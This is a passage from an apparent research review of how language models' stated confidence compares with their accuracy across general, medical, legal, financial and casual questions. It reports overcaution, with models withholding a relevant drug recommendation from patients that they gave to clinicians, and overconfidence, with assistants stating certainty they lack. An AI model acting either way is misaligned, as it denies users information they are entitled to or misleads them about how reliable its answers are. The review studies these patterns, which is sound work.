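Using a separate temperature for each group gave nearly the same result as using a separate cut-off for each. A temperature changes the confidence values in a group but leaves the answers in much the same order, so one cut-off on the corrected scale works like a different cut-off for each group on the original scale. Separate cut-offs are enough for a system that only decides whether to answer, but users who are shown the confidence need the corrected values.

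The disadvantage of pooling also depends on the target error rate. When Khan and Misri allowed 20% wrong answers, all three schemes answered between 71% and 74% of questions. Over ten random splits, the separate cut-offs met the 10% target only four times, and the other two schemes never met it.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) add a safety margin by choosing the most permissive cut-off at which the upper confidence limit for the error rate, not just the measured rate, is at most 10%. At the 95% level, even a group with no wrong answers needs at least 29 answers to pass. With five groups and Bonferroni's correction, each group needs at least 44.

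Their method arranges groups in a hierarchy. The system first applies the confidence cut-off for a question's narrowest group. If the answer falls below that cut-off, or the group had too little data to set one, the system tries the next broader group. If the answer meets none of the cut-offs, the system leaves the question unanswered. The cut-off for a broader group is fitted only on questions left unanswered at the narrower levels, which tend to be harder, so it has to be stricter.

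They tested three small open models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions. Since the questions all belong to one domain, they grouped the questions by difficulty instead. The table also includes a test in which the mix changed from equal thirds of easy, medium and hard questions to half hard questions. That test compared the single cut-off with a separate cut-off for each difficulty level, without the hierarchy.

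| Model | Answered with one cut-off | Answered with the hierarchy | Over 10% wrong after the mix changed: one cut-off | Over 10% wrong after the mix changed: separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 47% of trials | 0% of trials |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 32% of trials | 0% of trials |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 15% of trials | 11% of trials |

Using a separate cut-off for each domain, without a hierarchy, resulted in exactly as many answered questions as using a single cut-off, because there was only one domain.

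A single cut-off that is safe for one mix of questions can therefore fail for another, just as pooled ECE changes with the mix. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence. This could have exaggerated the problem, so they repeated the test using a different model's confidence. The single cut-off then exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, and the separate cut-offs did so in 2% to 7%.

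The hierarchy's protection came mostly from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues raised the single cut-off until the models answered only as many questions as they did under the hierarchy, it controlled errors about equally well. After the change in mix, the worst difficulty group had more than 10% of its answers wrong in 1.0% of trials for Qwen and 1.4% for Llama under either scheme. Only Gemma did somewhat better with the hierarchy, at 5.4% of trials against 8.6%. However, a developer wouldn't know in advance how far to raise the single cut-off, while the hierarchy finds a safe level automatically.

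This seems to conflict with the Laya results, where separate cut-offs let the model answer over six times as many questions at a lower error rate. The results probably differ because the groups do. In the matched comparison, hard questions were by definition those with low confidence, so a single high cut-off already removed them. Laya's questions with many options had high confidence and a high error rate, and no single cut-off could remove them without also removing better answers from other groups. Domains with opposite calibration errors are more like Laya's groups, so separate cut-offs should help with them, but the ARC experiment doesn't test this.

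Separate cut-offs also can't make a weak model useful. On MMLU-Pro, which has real subject groups, Qwen and Gemma were wrong more than 56% of the time, and no cut-off could meet the 10% error limit and still let them answer questions. Even when the method works, it controls the error rate in each group but not how many of the group's questions the model answers. Salem and colleagues recommend monitoring both, since people who ask about a difficult domain may rarely get an answer.

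## What measurements by domain have found in language models

Correcting each domain separately is worthwhile only if a model errs differently in different domains. To test the satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis, a study would have to ask the same assistant casual, medical, legal and financial questions, measure its confidence the same way each time, and report the signed gap between its confidence and its accuracy for each domain. Most studies cover only one domain, and many report the size of the error without its direction.

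### General knowledge and reasoning

On general questions, recent models are mostly overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy for eight models on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. All eight were overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 had a gap of +10.1 points and an ECE of 0.108. Because these values are so close, almost none of its error can have been underconfidence. On MMLU-Pro, which has no images, Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, and several other models were strongly overconfident. But both benchmarks include medical and business questions, so opposite errors could cancel in these averages.

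*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories as question-answering agents. Among answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more, those from GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but were right about 82% of the time, a gap of 16 points. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. These gaps cover only the top of the confidence scale, where there is little room for underconfidence. Across all six laboratories, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%.

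Some general questions produce underconfidence instead. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested were consistently underconfident on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and on English questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The same study found overconfidence in logical reasoning on LSAT-AR, where accuracy averaged 58.6%. These questions are logic puzzles from the American law school admission test and require no legal knowledge. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions but slightly underconfident on questions the benchmark classes as unknowable.

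When models express confidence in words, it is harder to tell whether they are overconfident or underconfident. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that strongly worded answers to MMLU questions were wrong 15% of the time for GPT-4o, 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version. The paper calls this the overconfidence rate, but it doesn't show whether confidence is above or below accuracy. If readers take GPT-4o's strong wording to mean an 85% chance of being correct, those answers are calibrated.

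### Widely known facts and local ones

In *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared two domains using the same models and the same way of asking for confidence. They wrote questions from Wikipedia articles in nine languages. The 1,306 general questions, such as what the capital of Lombardy is, came from articles that exist in many languages, and the 841 local questions, such as which singer trained a particular Cantonese opera performer, came from articles that exist in only one.

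Twelve models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, gave confidence scores from 0 to 100. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.13 on general questions and 0.50 on local ones. Translating the questions into English beforehand lowered these averages to 0.06 and 0.48.

The paper reports only the size of these errors, but its accuracy results show the direction for local questions. Confidence can't fall below zero, so a model can't be underconfident by more than its accuracy. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the published scores imply an average accuracy of at most 22% on local questions. Underconfidence can then account for at most 0.22 of the ECE of 0.50, which leaves at least 0.28 for overconfidence. The average signed gap must therefore be positive, and it is probably close to +50 points. This argument doesn't establish the direction for general questions, because accuracy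 on them was much higher.

So the same models can have very different calibration errors in two domains. But these domains don't correspond to casual and professional questions, and the local questions were also far harder.

### Medicine

Medical results show both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested one model on clinical cases and found it mildly underconfident overall. In most conditions where the model had to choose an answer, it was right every time, with a mean confidence between 75% and 85%. A model that is always right can't be overconfident, so those cases may have been too easy to reveal overconfidence.

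On the nine cases that combined moderate signs of an Alzheimer-type disorder with conflicting information, the same model got four right with a mean confidence of 72.8%, a gap of +28 points. A calibrated model with that confidence would get four or fewer right about 7% of the time. The paper also singled out this condition because it had the worst result, which makes chance a more plausible explanation.

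*SurgiQ* (2026) reports a signed gap of −3.3 points and an ECE of 0.036 on surgery questions for Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose open model, so nearly all of its calibration error was underconfidence. Meerkat-70B, which has extra medical training, was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.120. Confidence here is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, not a number it states.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested general-purpose models on three datasets of questions about medical images and found them overconfident in every condition. They were more overconfident on open-ended questions than on those with a fixed set of answers. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which also used three sets of medical image questions, found that a medically trained version of LLaVA-1.5 was overconfident, with an average ECE of 44.28%, while the general-purpose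 Molmo-7B had an ECE of 27.68%. The paper suggests that medical training may harm calibration, but LLaVA and Molmo differ in much more than that training. Both papers test how well models read scans, so their results may not apply to questions typed by a patient.

*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) asked models to judge medical statements. The medically trained models were better calibrated than the general-purpose ones, which suggests that medical training helped, but one of them, Meditron-7B, was still overconfident at confidences between 40% and 80%. Three small general-purpose models, from the Ministral, Qwen and Phi families, were overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

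In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 medical questions from eleven specialties, with 106 to 372 questions in each. They measured confidence from token probabilities, the model's rating of its own answer, and agreement among ten repeated answers. Their ECE and Brier scores show that calibration varies by specialty, but not whether the models are overconfident or underconfident in each one.

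Accuracy varied widely too. Mistral-7B answered 40% of the questions on infectious diseases correctly and 79% of those on biomedical engineering. In speech-language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, little better than guessing among four options, yet all scored at least 66% in clinical psychology. Such low scores from every model might mean that many answers in the key are wrong, which would make even a calibrated model look badly overconfident. The calibration reported for "medicine" therefore depends heavily on which specialties are included.

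### Law and finance

Law and finance have much less evidence. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, tested six open reasoning models with 4 to 33 billion parameters on six datasets:

| Dataset | Subject | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Legal reasoning | 21,167 |
| MMLU-Pro | General exam questions | 11,987 |
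| BBH | General reasoning | 6,509 |
| MedMCQA | Medicine | 6,150 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 5,000 |
| FinQA | Calculations with financial data | 1,138 |

Most of the confidence values in the benchmark come from separate programs, not from the models. These programs used a model's written reasoning or internal states to estimate whether each answer was right. They were trained on 10,000 questions from other datasets and may not work equally well in every domain. A poor result in medicine could therefore reflect a flaw in the program rather than in the model's own confidence.

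The models' stated confidence was the worst calibrated of the methods in the main comparison, with an ECE of 0.279, averaged equally over datasets and models, against 0.148 for the best program. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues used stated confidence to sort answers into right and wrong, they identified only 14% of the wrong ones. This suggests the models were overconfident, but the figure is an average over all six datasets, so it can't show whether they were overconfident or underconfident in law or finance.

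In the reliability diagrams, nearly every method produced a flat curve far from the diagonal on MedMCQA, while the curves for MMLU-Pro and BBH followed the diagonal more closely. FinQA and MATH fell in between, and the paper's main text doesn't describe the LegalBench curves. A flat curve means accuracy hardly changes with confidence, so a method can be overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. Neither the flatness nor the ECE shows whether overconfidence or underconfidence is more common.

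In the diagrams, the average ECE for stated confidence is also 0.202 instead of 0.279. The paper doesn't explain the difference. One possibility is that the diagrams pool the six models' answers, so that overconfidence in one model offsets underconfidence in another.

*Chinese Decision* suggests that its smallest model was overconfident about law, but Li and colleagues' 2024 MMLU result doesn't establish whether models were overconfident or underconfident about law or finance.

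### Ranking answers to professional questions

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions, with 250 in each of six groups. One group covers professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting. For each question, the models gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and Cacioli measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

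Mean AUROC was highest on professional questions (0.750) and lowest on formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662). The professional group ranked first in all 500 random resamples of the questions. The results for individual models are much less reliable. When Cacioli split the questions in half, a model's pattern across the six groups in one half had a median correlation of only 0.16 with its pattern in the other.

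AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so these results can't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Mean accuracy was 82.8% on professional questions, the lowest of the six groups, and 92.2% on humanities questions, the highest. A model with those accuracies that stated 90% confidence on every question would be overconfident by about 7 points on professional questions and underconfident by about 2 on humanities questions, which is the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts.

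Cacioli has published the individual answers and confidences, so other researchers could calculate the signed gaps. With 250 questions and 83% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a test on a single model would detect a gap of 5 points about half the time.

The study also shows how easily a program can create a false gap. In the first version, the program that read the replies inserted a confidence of 50 in 985 of the 47,151 observations because it had found none. Almost all of these came from GPT-oss-120B, which was right about 90% of the time, so each inserted value would have looked like underconfidence of 40 points. The share of missing values ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, and this difference alone could make the gaps in those groups differ by 6 points. The corrected version excludes these values and a few unreadable answers, leaving 46,157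 observations.

### Casual conversation

The hypothesis predicts overconfidence in casual talk, but this is the least measured domain because many casual questions, such as whether a friend's message sounds annoyed or which film to watch tonight, have no answer that can be marked right or wrong. When a casual reply does contain facts, it often makes several claims at once, and an evaluator has to decide which of them the model's confidence refers to.

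Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that had a single objective answer, needed no outside context and would have the same answer in future. These rules make a question set more reliable and easier to mark, but they exclude questions about opinions or current events, and follow-up questions that depend on earlier messages.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* comes closest to measuring calibration in conversation. It asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while they played different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. Calibration changed a great deal between roles, so the subject of a question can't be the only cause of a model's calibration errors.

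Some of the change may be noise. The paper reports calibration errors of up to 44%, but the models didn't always give a numerical confidence. If only 50 of the 250 answers had one, a calibrated model with 80% accuracy would have an expected ECE of about 0.14 with ten bins. The results give only the size of the error, not its direction. None of these relationships resembles that of friends chatting.

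The paper also describes a test closer to everyday use, in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots extracts from news articles and asked them to identify details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its replies, so at least 59.5% of the replies were wrong and unhedged. This is good evidence of overconfident wording, though it doesn't provide a signed gap.

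A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented the same answer either as the assistant's or as the user's. For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user but as high as 60% when it was attributed to the assistant. An evaluator who pastes in a reply and asks how likely it is to be right may therefore miss some of the overconfidence that users see.

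*From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) tested models on short factual questions about software development, drawn from real conversations. Every model stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. But software development is a technical subject, and reducing a conversation to a short question leaves out most of the conversation.

### The direction of error in each domain

The table gives the direction of the error where a study reports it. "Not reported" means that the study gives only the size of the error or describes the curve without giving a direction.

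| Domain | Source | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* | Gaps of up to +59.6 points on MMMU-Pro | Overconfident |
| General | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | GPT-5.6 Sol about +16 points, Fable 5 near 0, at high confidence | Overconfident or calibrated |
| General | Michael and colleagues | Overconfident on logic puzzles, underconfident on SciQ and SAT English | Both |
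| General | Jiang and colleagues | ECE of 0.13 on widely known facts | Not reported |
| Local facts | Jiang and colleagues | ECE of 0.50 | Overconfident, judging by accuracy |
| Software | *From Conversation to Evaluation* | Accuracy below stated confidence in every model | Overconfident |
| Medical | *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* | Accuracy of 100% at 75% to 85% confidence in most conditions | Mostly underconfident |
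| Medical | *SurgiQ* | Qwen2.5-72B −3.3 points; Meerkat-70B overconfident | Both |
| Medical | *Fact or Guesswork?* | Direction varies with model and confidence level | Both |
| Medical images | *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* | Accuracy below confidence in every condition | Overconfident |
| Medical images | *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* | ECE of 44.28% for the medically trained model | Overconfident |
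| Medical | Testoni and Calixto | Calibration varies by specialty | Not reported |
| Medical | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Flat curves on MedMCQA | Not reported |
| Legal | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Included in the average ECE | Not reported |
| Financial | Khanmohammadi and colleagues | Moderate calibration on FinQA | Not reported |
| Trivia in role play | *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* | Calibration varies with the relationship | Not reported |

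None of these studies shows the hypothesised pattern in a general-purpose assistant. GPT-5.6 Sol's +16 points on general questions and Qwen2.5-72B's −3.3 points on surgery match the pattern only when combined across models. The first figure uses stated confidence and covers only the most confident answers, while the second uses the probability of the chosen answer in a much older model. Comparing them therefore gives almost no evidence of how either model would do on the other's questions.

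Some results contradict the hypothesis. General-purpose models were overconfident about medical images, where the hypothesis predicts that liability concerns would make them cautious. They were underconfident on science and English exams, where a wrong answer carries no legal risk. The underconfidence on clinical cases does fit the hypothesis, but that study didn't test the model on casual questions, and a model that gets nearly everything right can easily be underconfident.

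Evidence from current assistants is also limited. Most of the medical and legal results come from open models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small, so they can't rule out the pattern in the assistants people use now.

### What exam questions leave out

Many of these questions come from exams or resemble them, and users' questions differ in ways that could change even the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that most medical question sets assume the correct answer is always among the options. A patient offers no options and may leave out the symptom that matters most. Suppose a model has 80% confidence and 80% accuracy on exam questions, and its confidence stays the same when essential information is missing. If a fifth of patients' questions lack essential information and the model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy drops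 to 64% and it becomes overconfident by 16 points.

Fixed answer options may also make models look better calibrated than they are in conversation, as the larger gaps on open-ended image questions suggest. The options let a model rule out wrong answers and catch a miscalculation when its result isn't listed.

Exam questions can also make a model look underconfident. Sets such as MMLU have been public for years, so a model may have seen some of the questions and answers in training. If that raises its accuracy more than its confidence, the model may look underconfident on the exam even if it isn't on new questions about the same subject.

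The required answer format also affects what a test can measure. Cacioli's prompt told each model to reply with exactly one letter and one number. In an ordinary conversation, an assistant might answer a question about a drug dose firmly and then advise the user to check with a pharmacist. The assistant may be expressing its caution through that advice, which a test limited to a letter and a number would not record.

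## Whether user approval and liability explain the gaps

Signed gaps by domain show where a model's confidence is wrong, but not why. Before attributing the gaps to user approval or fear of liability, an evaluator has to rule out the simpler possibility that the questions in one domain are harder.

### Harder questions, more overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same effect in language models. They preregistered their study, which means they recorded their planned analyses in advance, and gave eleven models six sets of questions. Averaging their published results over the models gives:

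| Question set | Task | Confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Science questions | 91.0% | 96.2% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN | Questions about a passage | 82.0% | 94.4% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 92.4% | 82.0% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles | 84.0% | 58.6% | +25 points |
| LifeEval | Life expectancy | 60.6% | 53.4% | +7 points |
| HaluEval | Judging supplied answers | 68.9% | 52.1% | +17 points |

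Weighted by the number of questions, mean confidence is about 81% and accuracy is about 72%. The paper's text gives 88% and 79%, which don't match its tables, but the overall gap is 9 points either way.

Only the two sets with the highest accuracy show underconfidence, but the sets differ in more than difficulty. The researchers supplied HaluEval's answers and made about half of them false, so its accuracy doesn't measure difficulty.

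Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles with a mean confidence of 86%, a gap of +50 points. GPT-o3 solved 97% of the same puzzles with a mean confidence of 82%, a gap of −15 points. There were only 86 puzzles, but gaps this large and in opposite directions are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval, a set of life-expectancy questions, to vary difficulty while keeping the subject the same. A guess must be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and narrower ranges are harder. With a range of 1 year, the models' mean confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance of success was 9.6%. With a range of 20 years, mean confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence was higher on easier questions, but it rose by only 46 points while the true chance rose by 82.

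The hard-easy effect was much stronger in ordinary chat models than in reasoning models. For every extra point of difficulty, overconfidence grew by an average of 0.73 points in chat models and 0.17 in reasoning models. Some reasoning models may have had an advantage, because many of their replies appeared to use exact values from the official life tables. The effect remained when Michael and colleagues excluded replies with any sign of this.

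### Opposite gaps from difficulty alone

Suppose a model is calibrated on questions it gets right 70% of the time, and its confidence changes by half a point for every point of accuracy. It follows this rule in every domain:

| Domain | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Medical | 90% | 80% | −10 points |

The satisfaction-and-liability hypothesis predicts this pattern, but here the subject has no effect on confidence. If the medical questions were the harder ones, the signs of the gaps would reverse. A model that states the same confidence on every question is the extreme case.

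The rule could arise without any bias. If a model can only roughly estimate how hard a question is, its best estimate of its chance of being right will be closer to its average accuracy than the true chance is. Michael and colleagues describe this as the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect in people. This explanation also fits many of the results by domain, such as underconfidence on clinical cases that a model nearly always got right and overconfidence on obscure local facts.

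But question difficulty can't explain every gap. On the true-or-false questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3 had similar accuracy, at 85% and 86%. Gemini's mean confidence was 99% and GPT-o3's was 83%, so Gemini was overconfident by 14 points and GPT-o3 was underconfident by 3. Something in their training presumably caused that difference.

### Do people prefer confident answers?

User approval can explain overconfidence in casual conversation only if people prefer confident answers and training passes that preference on to the model. The effect also has to be stronger there than in professional subjects.

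People seem to believe confident answers more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people read exchanges about placing puzzle pieces and rated how likely the latest move was to be correct. Their ratings averaged 77.6 out of 100 for moves with generic messages and 56.1 for moves with hedged messages. They accepted 78.3% of wrong moves after a generic message and 36.4% after a hedged one. More detailed messages also lowered the average rating, to 67.3, so hedging may not explain the whole drop.

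However, users can believe an answer without liking it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier study in which appropriately expressed uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than overly confident wording. If users generally react this way, their approval would reward good calibration.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests that people may prefer cautious answers in safety-critical domains but dislike them in casual conversation. If so, user approval alone could produce both halves of the hypothesised pattern, and liability wouldn't be needed to explain underconfidence in medicine.

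### Reward models and hedging

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers and compared the scores from five reward models. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged, though it may score a hedged right answer lower because the doubt was unnecessary. All five tended to score wrong answers lower when they were hedged. Their accuracy in picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6% when only the right answer was hedged.

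This is good evidence that training with these reward models would discourage hedging. It is weaker evidence about what people prefer, because a reward model can learn a preference that people don't share. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also reviews work in which plain statements scored higher than statements with words such as "certainly", so the reward may be for directness rather than claims of certainty.

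The hypothesis requires hedging to be penalized more in a casual answer than in a medical one. Fein and colleagues' results don't show whether it is, because they used questions on commonsense reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge.

### Calibration before and after training

Instruction tuning makes models less calibrated. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. When confidence was measured from token probabilities, ECE averaged 0.06 in the base models and 0.19 in the tuned ones, rising to 0.22 when the prompt used the chat format. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, ECE rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.61 in the tuned models with the chat format. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites an earlier study that found the opposite for confidence stated as a number, so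 the effect may depend on the model or on how the evaluator asks for confidence.

Instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with preference training, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. The result could help explain why models are overconfident in general. But because the comparison pools MMLU's 57 subjects, it doesn't show that training affects calibration more on casual questions than on professional ones.

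Preference training can harm calibration even when no user has expressed a preference. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with different methods. Supervised fine-tuning kept the model well calibrated, but reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, made it less calibrated. In the DPO pairs, the better answer was the correct training label and the worse one was a random wrong label or a blank, so human approval of confident wording can't have caused the damage. The result comes from one small model, but it means evaluators can't attribute a rise in overconfidence to users just because it appeared after preference training.

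Benchmarks may also encourage overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero score as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance. Training a model to do well on such benchmarks rewards guessing in medicine as much as in trivia, so it would produce overconfidence in both.

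### Have medical disclaimers become rarer?

Most of the evidence for the liability explanation concerns the warnings that accompany answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025 and counted disclaimers such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

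They didn't count advice to see a doctor, which models still often give. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended consulting a medical professional.

Explicit disclaimers haven't disappeared everywhere. Sharma and colleagues found none in answers about mammograms from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of children's hip X-rays, found them in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions about back pain, including every answer from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but in only 28% of answers about images.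 The studies used different prompts and slightly different definitions of a disclaimer, so they don't establish a single trend.

It is also unclear whether liability explains the warnings. Reis and colleagues found that more urgent cases got more urgent referrals, as one would expect if the model had simply learned good medical practice. A developer worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to leave out warnings about dangerous drug combinations, yet Sharma and colleagues found disclaimers in only 2.5% of answers about medication safety and drug interactions, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment.

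### Law, finance and the rules of safety tests

Concern about liability can affect a model more directly through safety tests. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark, accepts medical, legal and financial advice only if the answer includes a disclaimer. When scoring overreliance prevention, *WildSEEK* (2026) gives no credit to personalised high-stakes guidance, such as advice to someone in debt, unless it includes a disclaimer or a referral to a professional. A developer who trains a model to pass these tests will make it add warnings, even if no one fears a lawsuit.

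Other tests discourage excessive warnings. *MIRA* (2026) rates medical answers on separate five-point scales for disclaimers and deflection (avoiding the question). Its worst disclaimer rating goes to answers organised around avoiding liability instead of informing the reader. It scores factual accuracy separately, so an accurate answer can still score badly for excessive caution.

For law and finance, these rules show what evaluators want but not how often assistants comply. They also reward warnings without requiring lower confidence, so a model could satisfy them and still be overconfident in its legal advice.

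Refusals can affect the measured gap even if confidence doesn't change. Suppose a model has 80% confidence in its answers to 100 legal questions and would get 80 right. If it refuses to answer 10 that it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 90 is 89%, so it looks underconfident by 9 points. Evaluators should therefore report how many questions a model refused in each domain.

### The same case from a clinician and a patient

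In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of how the setting affects caution. They wrote 19 mental-health cases in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66% of answers to clinicians and 95% of answers to caregivers and patients. They disclaimed being a doctor, or being qualified to give medical advice, in 6% of answers to clinicians and 14% of answers to the other two groups. All 41 models recommended a professional less often to clinicians. Disclaimer rates showed no clear trend between model generations.

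The models also left out information that they could evidently provide. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug approved in the United States for binge-eating disorder. When asked directly about medication, the models recommended it in 91% of answers to clinicians and 79% of those to patients. When asked only what they would recommend, they named it in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of those to patients.

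This is consistent with the liability explanation, since an unsupervised patient is more likely to come to harm. But there is also little point in telling a clinician to consult a clinician, which may also explain the difference. The clinician's messages used clinical shorthand, while the patient's were informal and misspelled, so the models may have been responding to style as well as to the person's role.

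The study had no answer key and didn't measure confidence, so it can't show whether the models were less sure of their answers to patients. The patients' messages were casual in style but medical in subject, and they received the most cautious answers. An evaluator testing the hypothesis therefore has to specify whether "casual" refers to the topic or to the way people ask.

### Turning cautious wording into a probability

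"I'm not a doctor, but the maximum is four tablets a day" includes a warning but expresses no doubt about the number. An assistant could give that answer with 95% confidence, and removing the warning wouldn't raise that confidence. A warning doesn't necessarily indicate a greater risk of error either. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, which used ten invented cases, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that were potentially harmful.

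Hedges such as "probably" express doubt about the answer, but readers differ on how much. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) therefore represent each phrase as a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to survey answers about what the phrase means. "Maybe", for example, could be a symmetric curve centred on 50%, with density $6s(1-s)$ at probability $s$.

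To calculate ECE, they divide each answer among the confidence bins according to its curve. With five equal bins, a "maybe" answer would count as 0.30 of an answer in the middle bin, 0.25 in each bin next to it and 0.10 in each bin at the ends. If $w_{ib}$ is the share of answer $i$ that falls in bin $b$ and $y_i$ is its outcome, the accuracy in the bin is

$$\mathrm{acc}_b = \frac{\sum_i w_{ib}\,y_i}{\sum_i w_{ib}}$$

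This version of ECE isn't directly comparable with one based on stated numbers. Suppose a model attaches "maybe" to every answer and is right half the time. Readers take "maybe" to mean 50% on average, which matches the model's accuracy. But their interpretations vary, so the answers are spread across bins from near 0 to near 1, and accuracy is 50% in every bin. With narrow bins, ECE is about 0.19, all of it from the spread of interpretations. The spread doesn't affect the signed gap, which is the mean of the curve minus accuracy, or zero in this example.

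Assigning a value to each phrase also ignores the rest of the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how confident the whole statement sounds. It has several language models rate the statement and fits a beta distribution to the ratings. The mean gives the perceived confidence, and a narrower distribution means the ratings agree more closely. This method can handle an answer that contains both "I believe" and "almost certainly", but the models' ratings may differ from those people would give.

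To compare domains, an evaluator could ask people how likely each answer is to be correct, once with its disclaimer and once without. If removing "I'm not a doctor" doesn't change their estimates, the disclaimer shouldn't count as low confidence. The evaluator should run this check separately for medical and casual answers, because "likely" may suggest a different probability in a diagnosis than in a film recommendation.

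### A design that separates the causes

To test whether difficulty explains the gaps, an evaluator can match the domains on accuracy. The model answers each question many times, and the evaluator uses half of the answers to select casual and medical questions with the same range of accuracy. The evaluator then calculates the signed gaps from the other half, so that luck in the selection doesn't distort them. If the difference between the domains disappears after matching, difficulty explains it, but if opposite gaps remain, something else must be affecting confidence.

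Comparing a base model with its trained versions shows when a difference appears. If $g$ is the signed gap, the effect of training on the difference between the two domains is

$$D = \bigl(g^{\text{after}}_{\text{casual}} - g^{\text{before}}_{\text{casual}}\bigr) - \bigl(g^{\text{after}}_{\text{medical}} - g^{\text{before}}_{\text{medical}}\bigr)$$

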